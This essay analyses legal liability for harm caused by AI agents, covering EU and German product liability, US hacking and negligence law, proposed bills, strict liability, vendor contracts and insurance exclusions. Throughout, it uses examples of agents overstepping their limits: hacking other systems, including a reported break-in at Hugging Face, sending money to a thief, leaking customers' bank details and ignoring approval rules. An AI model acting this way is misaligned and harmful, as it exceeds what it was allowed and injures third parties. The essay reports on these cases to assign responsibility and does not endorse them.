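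A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. The German draft law adds factors relevant to AI agents, including the product's ability to learn, its cybersecurity and its foreseeable interactions with other products. Deutscher Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) explains that courts must also consider the control manufacturers keep after a sale, for example through updates. A vendor whose update makes an agent dangerous therefore has a weak defence if it argues only that the version it sold was safe.

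Alice's agent looks defective, because people are entitled to expect that a booking assistant won't break into other people's systems. But an agent can make a mistake without being defective. If an agent that checks identity documents accepts a forgery that would also have fooled a trained clerk, it may still be as safe as people are entitled to expect.

#### Getting at the evidence

A claimant who has sued and presented enough facts to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence. Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act* lists technical documentation, design records, test materials and monitoring data among the evidence that the defendant may have to hand over. The defendant may also have to compile information it already holds into a new document. If it disobeys the order, the court presumes that the product was defective.

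Courts must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut this presumption. It could matter more for agents than the disclosure rules, because a claimant who has the training records may still be unable to tell why a model took a particular action.

Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) summarises a parliamentary hearing in April at which experts disagreed about the German draft. The German Chamber of Industry and Commerce objected that the draft was too broad and didn't protect trade secrets enough. The national consumer federation wanted claimants to be able to demand evidence before suing, and to obtain it from third parties as well as defendants. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor, saw little practical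 need for disclosure before a lawsuit, since a defendant who knows that a court can order it has a reason to cooperate early.

Parliament later extended disclosure to third parties. According to A&O Shearman, a third party can refuse to reveal trade secrets, and a court won't presume a defect if the third party fails to disclose. A claimant who sues only the company that sold an agent may therefore get little evidence from the model's developer. Suing the developer as well would put more pressure on it, but would also add to the claimant's costs if she lost.

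#### What the Directive leaves out

The German justice ministry, quoted in Computer Weekly, describes compensable harm as death, injury, damage to health and damage to property not used exclusively for work. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* adds damage to privately used data. The answers below are inferences from those categories and assume that a defect caused the harm.

| Harm | Would the Directive cover it? |
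|---|---|
| A care agent orders the wrong drug and the patient falls ill | Yes |
| An agent deletes a family's only copies of its photographs | Probably, as damage to private data |
| The cloud provider loses income during the extra downtime | No, because this is a business's financial loss |
| Its customers lose money to identity thieves | Probably not, because the agent exposed their data without damaging it |
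| The accounts agent sends EUR 48,000 to a thief | No, for the same reason as the cloud provider's loss |

The new rules might therefore not help the victims in Alice's case, although her agent is a good example of a defective one. The victims would have to rely on negligence or another law, such as data protection law. The Directive is most useful to people whom an agent physically injures, but most business agents move money and information.

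### Claims under US law

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), so claimants have to rely on older laws. Some of these laws came up after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

#### Hacking laws and the problem of intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets anyone who lost at least USD 5,000 through unauthorised access bring a civil claim, but only if the access was intentional. Dickinson Wright considers intent hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

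A non-profit organisation, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September under California's hacking law. Hugging Face had indicated that it wouldn't sue, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST says the incident forced it to divert resources to educating regulators and the public, as The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports. It wants a court order to stop further unauthorised access. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". Because LASST doesn't claim that the agents attacked its own computers, it may find it difficult to show that such an indirect harm entitles it to sue.

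LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in effect since January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the section, which bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". Nothing in the quoted words relieves a claimant of proving the rest of her case. The hacking law still requires that the defendant acted knowingly, and a developer sued for negligence could presumably still argue that it took reasonable care.

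One way around the problem of intent is to ask whether a human who did the same things would have broken the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* criticises this approach because agents can take actions that would be very hard for a person, leaving judges and jurors with nothing familiar to compare them with. For instance, if 700 copies of an agent each perform a small part of a break-in, it is unclear which human a jury should imagine. The essay favours giving agents legal duties of their own. A court could then ask whether an agent had broken one, but it would still have to decide which company should pay.

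#### Carelessness, defects and misleading claims

Negligence doesn't require intent. A claimant could argue that a company knew, or should have known, that an agent was risky and deployed it without reasonable safeguards. US courts have also begun to treat some AI systems as products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed.

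Public authorities can use consumer protection law against companies that exaggerate how safe their products are. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, partly to stop the company from advertising ChatGPT as safe, accurate or reliable. Such a case could change how a company behaves without compensating any particular victim.

#### When the vendor answers too

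In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant argues that a company selling AI hiring software can be liable for discrimination as the employer's agent. A federal court in California allowed him to proceed on that theory. The "agent" here is the vendor, a legal person, so the theory does not depend on whether software can be an agent. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated.

The theory seems to suit vendors whose software helps perform a task the employer would otherwise do itself, such as rejecting applicants. It less clearly covers a developer who supplies only a general-purpose model. The theory also comes from discrimination law, so it wouldn't by itself make a vendor liable for a misdirected payment.

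#### The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to hacking by AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to provide reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. The federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop offences.

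Hawley has argued that anyone who makes a faulty product should pay for the harm it causes, and *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes him as pushing for strict liability. Under his bill, which is narrower, a developer with reasonable safeguards would apparently not be liable even if its agent hacked a hospital. An operator's liability depends on recklessness, which is an odd term to apply to an agent, and an earlier outline in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* suggests that the operator must have been reckless. Both versions concern hacking, so neither would cover a payment to a false account.

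The bill had not become law when Dickinson Wright wrote about it on 9 November. A new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both houses, begins in January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the bill hasn't passed by then, it lapses and its supporters have to introduce it again. Hawley has also sponsored the AI LEAD Act with Senator Dick Durbin. It would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley). This could help more victims than the first bill because the act isn't limited to hacking.

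### Strict liability

Under *strict liability*, a defendant has to pay for harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. The EU Directive applies a form of strict liability to defective products. A broader rule could cover any harm an agent causes, including the cloud provider's lost income and its customers' stolen money.

The law has long imposed strict liability for some dangers. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a reservoir's owner had to pay when its water escaped and flooded a neighbouring mine, without proof that he was careless. Some of IMDA's lawyers compared an agent that exceeds its instructions to the escaping water. Others doubted that an agent counts as a dangerous thing, since most agents cause only minor problems, such as badly booked meetings.

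The rules on animals offer a closer comparison because they distinguish between kinds of danger. Under the traditional common-law rule, the keeper of a tiger pays for any injury it causes. The owner of a dog pays without proof of carelessness only if she knew the dog was dangerous. By analogy, a company that knows its agent sometimes ignores approval rules would pay for the resulting harm without proof of carelessness, while other companies would be liable only for negligence. But this would reward companies for not testing their agents, so the rule would also have to cover companies that should have known. It is also unclear whether a company's knowledge about one version of a model would count as knowledge about the next.

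#### Compensation and incentives

Strict liability helps victims most when they can't tell who was at fault. IMDA describes a scheme in which the developer, system provider and deployer share liability. A victim can claim from any of the three, which then divide the cost among themselves. A simpler version would require one of them to pay first. For business agents, the deployer seems the best choice. The 300 people whose bank details went to a stranger can see which company sent the email but can't easily find out which model wrote it.

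Under strict liability, careless companies pay more over a year than careful ones because they cause more accidents. Critics object that the rule treats the two alike, which is true only of a single accident. Suppose each accident costs EUR 50,000. A careless company that causes ten in a year pays EUR 500,000, and a careful one that causes two pays EUR 100,000. If safeguards costing EUR 100,000 would cut the careless company's accidents to two, it could save EUR 300,000 by adopting them, and no judge would have to decide which safeguards were reasonable.

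Strict liability can also discourage a company from using an agent that does more harm than good even when used carefully. Suppose an agent earns its deployer EUR 1 per task but, despite every reasonable safeguard, causes strangers an average loss of EUR 2. Under negligence, the company can keep running the agent because it doesn't have to compensate them. If strict liability makes the company pay for those losses, it loses an average of EUR 1 per task and has a reason to stop.

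These incentives depend on victims bringing claims and companies being able to pay. A vendor with EUR 50,000 in the bank has little financial reason to prevent a EUR 5 million accident that it could not pay for. Users may also be less careful if losses are shifted away from them. A court could reduce that risk by letting the company recover part of the cost from a user who, for example, deliberately switched off the approval rule.

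#### Limits on what a company might owe

The strongest argument against broad strict liability is that nobody can say how large the losses might be. A reservoir can flood only the land around it, but a fault in a popular agent can simultaneously affect a million users and the people they deal with. Companies might withdraw useful products because they couldn't estimate the cost of keeping them on sale.

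A liability cap makes the cost easier to estimate but leaves some losses with victims. If an accident causes EUR 5 million of harm and the cap is EUR 1 million, the victims recover 20 per cent of their losses on average. The cap also weakens the incentive to prevent large accidents. A safeguard that would reduce the harm from EUR 5 million to EUR 2 million saves the company nothing, because it would owe EUR 1 million either way.

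IMDA also mentions limiting liability by the number of steps between the agent and the victim. In Alice's case, a one-step limit might allow the cloud provider to claim compensation but not its customers. That would seem backwards, since the provider can buy better security and its customers can do very little to protect themselves. If strict liability applied only to consumer products, it would cover Alice's assistant but not the accounts agent that sent out the 300 people's bank details.

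Strict liability could also be limited to high-risk uses. A list of such uses would probably include medical treatment but not booking a yoga class, so it would leave out Alice's case. The danger in her case came from the agent's browser, its access to private data and its permission to work unattended. A rule based on those powers would apply whatever task she had given it.

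## Contracts and insurance: moving the loss to someone else

Companies can agree in advance, by contract, who will pay if an agent causes a loss. The company in the payment case has a contract with the vendor of its accounts agent, and the vendor has one with the developer of the model. Sellers usually write the standard terms, so each tends to pass the loss on to its customer. As the last customer, the company can negotiate the terms, buy insurance or bear the loss itself.

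### Responsibility clauses and indemnities

Section 14 of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, covers "dots", OpenAI's name for its autonomous agents, and related features. The terms apply to businesses and individuals. The main provision is "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." The customer must also set suitable limits, review what the agents do and report payment errors to the bank or payment provider. The section gives the customer no right to have OpenAI reverse a payment. Anthropic similarly makes its consumers responsible for "all Actions".

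Meta's commercial terms, in force since 30 October, are broader. According to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*, business customers are "solely responsible for and assume any and all risks associated with" Meta's AI features. A business accepts these terms by continuing to use Meta's products.

National Law Review objects that the customer has the least insight into how the model behaves. That objection is strong if the vendor suddenly changed the agent, but weak if the customer gave the agent unlimited access to a bank account. A fairer clause would make the vendor pay for losses caused by faults in the agent and its updates, and the customer pay for losses caused by the goals and permissions it chose. But the two sides would often disagree about the cause, for instance when an agent misreads an unclear instruction. A clause that puts all losses on the customer avoids that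 dispute, but makes the customer pay even when the vendor is at fault.

An *indemnity* is a promise to cover the cost of claims that outsiders bring against the other party. OpenAI gives one to businesses that build on its models or use its enterprise products, but only for claims that the output infringes somebody's intellectual property. It doesn't apply if, for example, the customer ignored a safety feature or combined the output with another company's product. The last exception could matter a great deal for an accounts agent, because its output goes straight into a bank's software. In any case, the indemnity doesn't cover misdirected payments or claims from the 300 people whose bank details the accounts agent sent to a stranger.

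Business customers often have to indemnify the vendor instead. Meta requires this of businesses that use its Business Agents, which can answer a shop's customers on WhatsApp. If the agent misstates the shop's refund policy, the shop may have to compensate the customer and pay for Meta's legal defence.

A vendor can also ask its customers to give up claims in advance. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* describes terms from November 2026 that lawyers thought might bar businesses from bringing even unrelated claims against OpenAI. OpenAI said it hadn't intended this, and within hours of Digiday's first enquiry it limited the waiver to claims arising from a business's own agent. The waiver therefore still covers the kind of claim this section is about.

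### Caps on damages

Even a vendor at fault rarely owes the whole loss. A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, since replaced, limited each side's total liability to what the customer had paid in the twelve months before the event. OpenAI's later terms keep this limit, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated summary.

Suppose the company pays its vendor EUR 30,000 a year under a similar cap. A careless update removes the agent's hold on new account numbers, and the agent sends EUR 400,000 to fraudsters before anyone notices. The company can recover at most EUR 30,000 from the vendor and bears the other EUR 370,000.

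| Situation | Most the vendor owes | Left with the company |
|---|---|---|
| The company has paid a full year's fees | EUR 30,000 | EUR 370,000 |
| The loss occurs two months after signing | EUR 5,000 | EUR 395,000 |
| The company has negotiated a cap of EUR 90,000 | EUR 90,000 | EUR 310,000 |
| An exception to the cap applies | EUR 400,000 | Nothing |

A new customer can recover especially little because it has paid so little in fees. A cap on total liability can also leave nothing for a second loss in the same year. Trial versions may have even lower caps. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit liability for features still in testing to USD 1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less, and provide no indemnity for them.

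Suing for negligence instead of breach of contract may not avoid the cap. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), which a newer version has replaced, also applied its cap to negligence and strict product liability. Such terms also commonly exclude indirect losses like lost profits, so a company whose factory stood idle after a misdirected payment might be unable to claim for the lost production.

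OpenAI's 2025 agreement made exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. In an example from Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026), a customer asks for ten chairs at USD 100 each, but the agent gets stuck in a loop and buys one chair 1,000 times, spending USD 100,000 instead of USD 1,000. The customer might argue that this was gross negligence, which broadly means serious disregard of an obvious risk. Its case would be much stronger if the vendor had seen the same loop in testing and released the agent anyway.

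A customer often has to prove that the supplier was careless to recover anything. Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI* explains that UK law normally requires a supplier to use reasonable care and skill, and that contracts often replace this with "good industry practice". Good practice might include testing before release, starting with tightly restricted agents and telling customers about known limitations. Suppliers don't usually promise accurate results, so a vendor that took these steps may owe nothing if its agent pays a thief.

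Vendors have a reasonable argument for caps. If a vendor accepted full liability and one faulty update cost each of its 1,000 customers EUR 400,000, it would owe EUR 400 million. Few software companies could pay that, so a promise of unlimited liability might be worth little. But this argument supports capping the vendor's total liability for one fault more than it supports capping each customer's claim at one year's fees.

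A company can estimate what a higher cap is worth. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the vendor will be liable for a EUR 400,000 loss, raising the cap from EUR 30,000 to EUR 400,000 is worth about EUR 3,700 a year, provided the vendor can pay. The company should prefer the higher cap if the vendor charges less than that. It could also spend the money to prevent the loss, for example by having someone phone suppliers about new account numbers.

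### Writing the agent's limits into the contract

Many contracts for agents are adapted from ordinary software contracts, in which the vendor supplies a tool and the customer is responsible for its use. Mondaq's *Contracting For Agentic AI Solutions* argues that a vendor whose agent performs a specific task, such as answering suppliers' payment questions, should accept terms closer to those of an outsourcing firm. The contract would describe the work, list what the agent may and may not do, and require a person's approval in certain cases. These terms seem reasonable when the vendor controls how the agent works, but less suitable for a general-purpose tool, where the customer builds and directs the agent.

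Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) advises customers to confirm that an act beyond the agent's agreed limits counts as a breach of contract. In the payment case, the contract could include the 30-day rule for new account numbers. If the agent broke that rule, the company wouldn't have to prove the vendor was careless, but it would still need a higher cap, or an exception to the cap, to recover the full EUR 48,000.

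A list of limits also protects the vendor. Mayer Brown's *Contracting Opportunities And Challenges For Emerging Agentic AI Companies* (2026) recommends that vendors include one because a court might otherwise hold them responsible for a wide range of acts. The list can also specify how the customer's changes affect the vendor's promises. If the finance manager turned off the 30-day rule to catch more discounts, the vendor shouldn't have to pay for any resulting loss.

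### A right to undo purchases

The company could agree with its regular suppliers that it may cancel an order within two working days if its agent placed it without a person's approval. This clause would have to be in the contract with the seller. Mayer Brown lists rollback among the technical controls a customer can demand from the agent's vendor, but rollback can only restore the customer's own records and can't make a furniture shop take back 990 chairs.

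If an agent orders the chairs at six on Friday evening, a 48-hour period expires on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. Two working days would give the staff until Tuesday evening. The clause also needs to specify who pays for the return. It can't do much about goods that someone has already used or a hotel room for a night that has passed.

Sellers have reason to resist, because if the price of chairs falls after the order, the buyer could cancel a good order, blame its agent and buy again for less. To prevent this, the seller could demand to see the instruction the agent received, or charge a cancellation fee. A 2 per cent fee on a USD 100,000 order would be USD 2,000, which is little to pay for undoing a serious mistake but enough to discourage a buyer who would save only 1 per cent by reordering.

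Such a clause would not help with the EUR 48,000, because a thief hasn't agreed to one. With honest sellers, the clause means the buyer doesn't have to rely on their goodwill.

### Updates that give an agent more power

A contract that describes the agent accurately when the parties sign it may be wrong a month later. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI had to notify customers if an update materially reduced what a service could do, and they could then end the contract. The same clause gave them no right to leave when an update added functions, though these can also increase the risk of loss. If an accounts agent that pays suppliers gains the ability to edit their bank details, one deception could lead it to change an account number and then send money to the new account.

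Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) recommends that the vendor and customer decide which changes to an agent need notice, testing or the customer's approval, such as access to a new kind of data, a connection to another company's service or the removal of a confirmation step. A retailer might let an agent check the status of an order but want to assess separately whether it may request refunds. The parties should also agree on who can suspend a feature, what happens to actions already in progress, and who pays if the vendor enables a change without approval.

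The vendor should install repairs at once but deliver new powers switched off, so that the company can decide whether to turn them on. If every update required approval, an urgent security repair could wait for weeks while a manager was on holiday.

That still leaves updates that change an agent's behaviour without adding any function, such as a new model that is worse at spotting suspicious invoices. Mayer Brown suggests that customers could call such an update a breach of the duty of good faith, but that argument would be uncertain after a loss. The company would do better to ask for notice and enough time to test the new version on old invoices. A vendor that uses another developer's model can promise this only if the developer gives it notice too.

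### What a contract can't move

A contract between the company and its vendor doesn't bind strangers. The 300 people whose bank details leaked can sue the company even if the vendor has agreed to pay for such accidents. The company can ask the vendor for the money, but if the vendor is insolvent, the company has to pay the claims itself. OpenAI's responsibility clause also doesn't stop a stranger from suing OpenAI, and a manufacturer can't use its terms to avoid liability to injured people under the EU's Product Liability Directive.

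A business also has to answer to its own customers, as Air Canada did for its chatbot. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) explains that customers may also have claims for breach of contract or of statutory duties. The business can limit some of these claims in its terms, but unfair terms don't bind consumers in the EU, the UK and some other places. Meta amended its UK consumer terms for Muse after discussions with the CMA. Businesses usually get less protection from harsh terms than consumers do, so a shop may owe its customers the full loss and recover only a year's fees from its vendor.

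Regulatory duties also stay where they are, as the UK regulators' statements make clear. Dickinson Wright points out that the Hawley and Murphy bill on hacking by agents runs counter to terms that make customers solely responsible. If the bill passes, a developer could recover some of its costs from a customer under an indemnity, but couldn't make the customer the defendant in its place.

### Insurers exclude generative AI

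A company can pay an insurer to take on losses that its vendor won't. Many businesses have a *commercial general liability* policy, which covers claims against them for injury, property damage and some other harms, such as defamation. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording, introduced optional forms that insurers can use to exclude generative AI from this cover.

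| Form | What it excludes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products and completed work |

The descriptions of the last two come from the Insurance Services Office forms themselves, CG 35 08 (*Exclusion*, 2025) and its companion, CG 40 48. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by the Big "I", an association of US insurance agents, describes the broadest one. It quotes a definition that covers any system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and code, which almost certainly includes an agent built on a language model.

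It is less clear which harms "arise out of" generative AI. Suppose an agent schedules the maintenance of a shop's lift, a mechanic skips an inspection, and the lift injures a customer. The insurer might argue that the agent's schedule contributed to the accident, while the shop might argue that the mechanic caused it. Before the exclusion, the shop wouldn't have had to argue about this with its insurer.

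Insurers have started to use the forms. The broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* reports that CG 40 47 is beginning to appear on policies, and Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* says commercial insurers have moved from "discussing to implementing" AI exclusions. Neither gives the share of policies affected, so a business has to check its own policy for an exclusion.

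Other kinds of insurance may still pay. The law firm Fenwick explains that, even without mentioning AI, cyber policies could traditionally cover a data breach involving AI, and policies for technology companies could cover software errors. Insurers increasingly want to remove this ambiguity. Some explicitly cover AI, but exclusions are more common.

The general liability exclusions probably make no difference to the EUR 48,000 payment, because money sent to a thief is the company's own loss and involves no injury or property damage. The company would need fraud insurance, and its claim could depend on the policy's exact wording. If the policy covers payments that a fraudster tricks "an employee" into making, the insurer could argue that no employee was tricked. The company should settle that point before it lets the agent make payments.

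### Whether insurability justifies reliance

An insurer's willingness to cover an agent is some evidence that the risk is tolerable, because the insurer loses money if it underestimates its payouts. The evidence is stronger if the insurer has inspected the insured company's controls and charges less for good ones, such as a hold on payments to new accounts. A policy sold after only a short questionnaire is much weaker evidence. Insurance may also make the company less careful unless the company has to pay part of each loss.

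A refusal to insure doesn't prove that the agent is unsafe either. Insurers may have too few past claims to set a price, or they may fear many claims at once, like the vendor with 1,000 customers. An insurer can pay for one burnt warehouse out of the premiums on many others, but a fault in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of policyholders on the same day.

A premium also reflects what the insurer expects to pay, which may be far less than the harm. A premium can therefore be low because few victims claim, even if the agent is unsafe. Suppose the accounts agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of leaking the 300 people's bank details, and each person would lose EUR 400 on average. The expected harm is EUR 1,200 a year, but if only one victim in ten claims, the insurer expects to pay EUR 120.

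The company and its insurer agreed to that price without the consent of the 300 people, who get none of the savings from the agent. Even those who get their EUR 400 back may spend weeks dealing with the identity theft. To justify exposing them to the risk, a company should count the full EUR 1,200, including losses that nobody will claim for, and ask whether the agent needs access to their details at all.
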